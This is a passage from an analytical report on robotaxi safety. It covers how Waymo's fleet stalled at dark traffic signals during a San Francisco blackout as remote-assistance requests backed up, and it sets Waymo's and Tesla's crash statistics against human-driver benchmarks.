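On that Saturday, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, according to Fortune. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that traffic lights started to go dark around noon and that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area before 11 p.m.

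The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops. In some cases, they also sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble.

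At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Waymo attributes this to the scale and length of the blackout. The sun had also just set, which may have made unlit signals harder to recognise. Answers came more slowly, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. One resident told Fortune about five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

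Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since many cars stopped more than once.

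The blocked streets affected emergency crews. At least three Waymo cars got in their way, according to SFCTA. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and firefighters had trouble reaching two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

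Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggested three possible causes soon afterwards. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected all the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the third. A loss of connection may also have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks. Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble.

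Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there receive the reason for the dark signals and send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised and described a new way of prioritising problems. They declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to answer faster.

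### How the queue grew

A service with plenty of helpers can still break down within minutes if many cars need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy about 8 helpers. If the company has 20 helpers on duty and the requests are independent, more than 20 requests will be in progress at once only about 0.02% of the time.

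In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent. If every car now sends ten requests an hour, handling them would take about 83 helpers. The 20 on duty can answer 2,400 of the 10,000 requests each hour, so the backlog initially grows by 7,600 an hour.

The queue soon grows more slowly, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach another dark signal. It levels off when the moving cars request help only as often as the helpers can answer, which is 40 times a minute. If each car makes one request for every six minutes of driving, that happens when 240 cars are moving. The other 760 are stopped, with 20 getting help and 740 waiting an average of 18.5 minutes. The fleet gets close to this state in about 20 minutes.

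Hiring enough people for such a day would mean employing 63 extra helpers who are nearly always idle. Reducing the number of questions is cheaper. If each car sent only two questions an hour, 17 helpers could keep up. Waymo's blackout marking reduces the number because one decision about a whole district replaces many nearly identical questions. But somebody has to recognise the pattern, and the next emergency may produce different questions.

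### Is it safe to stop?

Several companies told Markey that their cars would reach a minimal risk condition, by stopping or pulling over, if they lost contact with their helpers. His office points out that this assumes the cars can reach a safe place without help.

The cars at the dark junctions were still in contact with their helpers and were waiting for an answer. Waymo says in its filing that its cars wait until a helper has dealt with the request. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, if a helper doesn't respond for any reason. A similar limit on how long the cars waited might have cleared some of San Francisco's junctions, if the cars had found somewhere to park.

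Smith has argued for four years that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. He thinks a system that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, when a human driver wouldn't, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4.

Pulling over isn't always safer than staying still. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman who was trapped under it because its software responded to a collision by pulling over. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a helper confirms it, so their safety also depends on detecting anyone trapped under them.

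Even when stopping is the right choice for each car, it can be the wrong choice for the fleet. Traffic can usually get around a single stopped car, but the risk is much greater when many cars stop together. Suppose an ambulance has four routes to a hospital, and each has a 10% chance of being blocked by a stopped robotaxi. If the stops are independent, the chance that all four routes are blocked is 1 in 10,000. If one fault stops the whole fleet, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

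Fleets have stopped for other reasons too. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the road in Wuhan, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some stalled on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). In July, Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday traffic and blocked the road for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). An earthquake could stop cars for several reasons at once, including dark signals, damaged roads, failed networks and gridlock.

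### Keeping the car away from trouble

Operators can also avoid a situation by narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo has done by withdrawing from freeways and pausing service in bad weather. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later it paused service again, this time before the storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

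This method doesn't require the car to recognise its own limits, because people make the decision for it. It works well when they can predict the problem, as with a storm. Nobody predicted the substation fire, and Waymo suspended its service nearly six hours after the first signals went dark. Cars already on the road also have to drive back through the conditions their operator wants them to avoid.

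In California, local emergency officials can now declare an area closed to driverless cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports, and they must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, according to CDLLife. However, an order to leave does little if the cars are stuck in a queue for help.

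### An admission or sound engineering?

Koopman writes that the industry has "already admitted defeat" on handling every edge case autonomously. He describes today's services as hybrids of computer and human drivers that would not be viable without remote help, except in very restricted conditions. He does not object to this if companies do it safely. Waymo calls its helpers a "helpful safety redundancy" and says its cars request help less often per mile than they used to. Markey (2026) criticizes the companies but accepts that helpers are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

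Waymo's helpers were only a backup at most of the dark signals, where the cars could manage without them. At some signals the cars needed help, and they stopped and waited when nobody answered. Koopman is therefore right that part of the tail remains unsolved. But asking for help is also sensible engineering, because it lets a company run a service without first solving every rare situation that leaves time for a reply.

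Koopman also asks whether companies can manage with few enough helpers to make money. At Waymo's February ratio, the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 helpers on duty. That seems affordable for a fleet of that size, and fewer requests per mile would lower the number. Emergencies are harder to plan for, because companies can't tell much from an ordinary day about how many helpers a blackout would require.

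Markey asked the companies how often helpers change what a car was going to do, which would show how much the cars depend on that help. None of the companies answered, and on 31 March 2026 he asked NHTSA to investigate.

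## Are robotaxis safer than human drivers all the same?

A sceptic could argue that even if robotaxis handle some rare situations badly, the unsolved tail may be more of a nuisance than a danger if the cars already injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's data supports the claim about injuries, but can't yet show whether the same is true of deaths.

### Waymo's crash comparison

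Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars drove 92.1 million of them in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

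| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, and the intervals are calculated from those counts. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

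That benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark's injury crash rate upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This adjustment is harder to check, and it matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's cars have similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. More than half of the 1,023 expected injury crashes therefore come from San Francisco. Even if that city's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be 76%.

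### Do other studies agree?

Waymo's researchers published two studies using the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the first covering 7.1 million miles and the second 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the first study found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA in those years, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes across all companies.

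Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall (95% interval 60–75%), and 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. The San Francisco result may look weaker than Waymo's own partly because the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area and gives no extra weight to the busy districts where Waymo drives most.

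Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In a study of 25.3 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers set different rates for automated miles, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

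Empty cars make the injury figures look better because they have fewer people to hurt, but they can't explain most of the reduction in injuries. In the 64 IIHS crashes, 31 of the Waymo cars were empty, and 6 of those were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others did, the reduction in crashes with a known or possible injury would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

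### Tesla and other operators

Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Among crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, Teoh and colleagues counted 41 involving driverless Cruise cars and 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts don't show which company's cars were safer.

Tesla published its first driverless safety report in October 2026. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), its cars had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities with no injuries and no airbag deployments. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. If so, an average driver would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance (e<sup>−9</sup>) of avoiding them all. But Waymo's cars would have had about two injury crashes over that distance,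 and about a 1 in 8 chance of having none. Tesla's record is therefore too short to show whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's.

The claim of no injuries is also in doubt. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data through September, one of which put someone in hospital. The companies may define an injury crash differently, but the two accounts aren't obviously consistent. Tesla had also claimed "zero notable incidents" in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), although Motorhead lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July.

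Those 24 crashes happened over nearly 2 million miles, a rate of about 12 per million. The IIHS sample has 372 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, from a period when companies mostly had to report smaller incidents too. This suggests Tesla's cars crash more often, but the evidence is weak because 24 crashes is a small sample, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 18 per million. The IIHS researchers also removed incidents in places such as car parks, which may still be in Tesla's count.

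An earlier claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers is harder to interpret. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (EVXL, 2026) compares this with Tesla's estimate that average drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. But the two figures may rest on different definitions of a collision, and most of the robotaxis had safety monitors who could have prevented other crashes.

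Tesla also compares its supervised driver assistance with a "US average" that it estimates partly from crashes in its own manually driven cars. Senator Markey's office (2026) says Tesla's figures have "serious statistical problems". Even correct figures would be weak evidence of how safe the cars are without a driver, because the supervising driver prevents some crashes.

### How many miles are enough?

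The calculation that limits the rate of new hazards after a clean test also works for deaths. If deaths are independent and occur at an average rate of *r* per mile, the 95% upper bound after *n* miles without one is the rate at which such a record has only a 5% chance:

e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

A car would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles. This figure comes from the "rule of three", which means dividing 3 by the death rate per mile (3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million).

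Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires around 96 deaths. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car's safety before its release.

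Waymo has now driven about as far as they required. Lambert reports that its cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, their total would have reached about 360 million by early December. But the rule of three applies only to a record without deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, but at least two involving Waymo's cars followed in 2025. In January, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another vehicle. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a stopped Waymo, and another driver then ran over the motorcyclist. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo misjudged an unusual scene.

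A fair comparison has to count human drivers in the same way, including those who were involved in a fatal crash but did not cause it. In the IIHS data, one human driver was involved in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles driven. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were no safer than average, they would still have had about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer, and about a 15% chance of being in three or fewer.

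The data is encouraging but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately. Its reduction in serious injuries and deaths combined is statistically significant but rests on only three crashes.

### Why can a car crash less and still fail in the tail?

Many crashes happen in ordinary situations because the driver is distracted, drunk, tired or driving too fast. A robotaxi doesn't drink or look at a phone, and its makers can program it to keep to the speed limit. It can avoid most of these crashes even if it is no better than a person at understanding unusual scenes.

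Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 human crashes come from such common causes and 10 from rare situations. A car that avoids 85 of the 90 but crashes three times as often in rare situations would have 5 + 30 = 35 crashes. That is 65% fewer than people have, close to the IIHS result, so a low average crash rate is compatible with poor judgement in rare situations.

The types of crash that Waymo avoids fit this explanation. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. Drivers can often prevent such crashes by paying attention and giving way. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88, 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

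In most of those crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang examined, driverless cars from all companies hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

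Rare situations also cause many failures that aren't counted as crashes. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may harm a patient without touching anyone. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed by stopping in a bad place. This exclusion is necessary to match police data, which doesn't list untouched vehicles either, but it means the comparison can't measure obstruction.

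Waymo's comparison also leaves out near misses. The company reported no collisions in the 12 school bus citations it linked to its first software fault, or in the 11 closed-lane entries of autumn 2026. If all 23 events had injured someone during the comparison period, the number of injury crashes would have risen from 182 to 205, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%. If all 23 had caused a serious injury, the number of serious-injury crashes would have risen from 3 to 26, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 55%. A few dozen tail failures can therefore barely change the overall injury rate, but they could greatly worsen the serious-injury record if they happened to cause such injuries.

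### What the averages may hide

Critics object that Waymo chooses where it drives. Its cars keep to urban roads that it has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers. Local benchmarks answer much of this objection, because the human drivers in the comparison face similar streets. IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). But local benchmarks don't measure how the cars would perform elsewhere. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

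The software also keeps changing, but the comparison combines every version since 2020. Waymo replies that newer miles make up most of the total and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Changes in safety are easier to detect for common outcomes than for rare ones. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have two or three injury crashes a week on average, so if a new release doubled that rate, the increase would probably show up within a month or two. They have a serious-injury crash only about once every 23 weeks, so a doubling of that rate could take several years to notice.

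A fault shared by the whole fleet makes the delay more dangerous. Suppose a new release causes a fatal mistake in a situation that comes up once every 10 million miles. A fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week would kill someone about every two and a half weeks until the company noticed and intervened. Years of good results with earlier software would not have revealed the fault, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for it, because they treat crashes as independent events with a steady rate. But a company can correct or withdraw a whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

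Other hazards may have been present from the start without yet causing a death. If one of them killed someone every 200 million miles on average, it would add 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly half the current American death rate. There would still be a 26% chance that it had caused no deaths in Waymo's first 271 million miles.

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars mishandled the challenging situations that people meet over a lifetime, many of which its fleet meets regularly. The argument is good for situations that recur often, such as another driver running a red light, but much weaker for those that arise once in 200 million miles. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced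 the other driver. But human drivers had all of these crashes, so the test couldn't reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

Waymo cites a separate RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo's cars have a far better injury record than human drivers, so this is a strong argument for letting them operate where they already do. It is a weaker argument for expanding rapidly to new kinds of road, where the cars may lose some of that advantage.

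Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. He is right about average safety, because one crash is almost no evidence of the crash rate. But a single event can reveal a fault that most of a fleet shares, as the school bus incident in Atlanta did.
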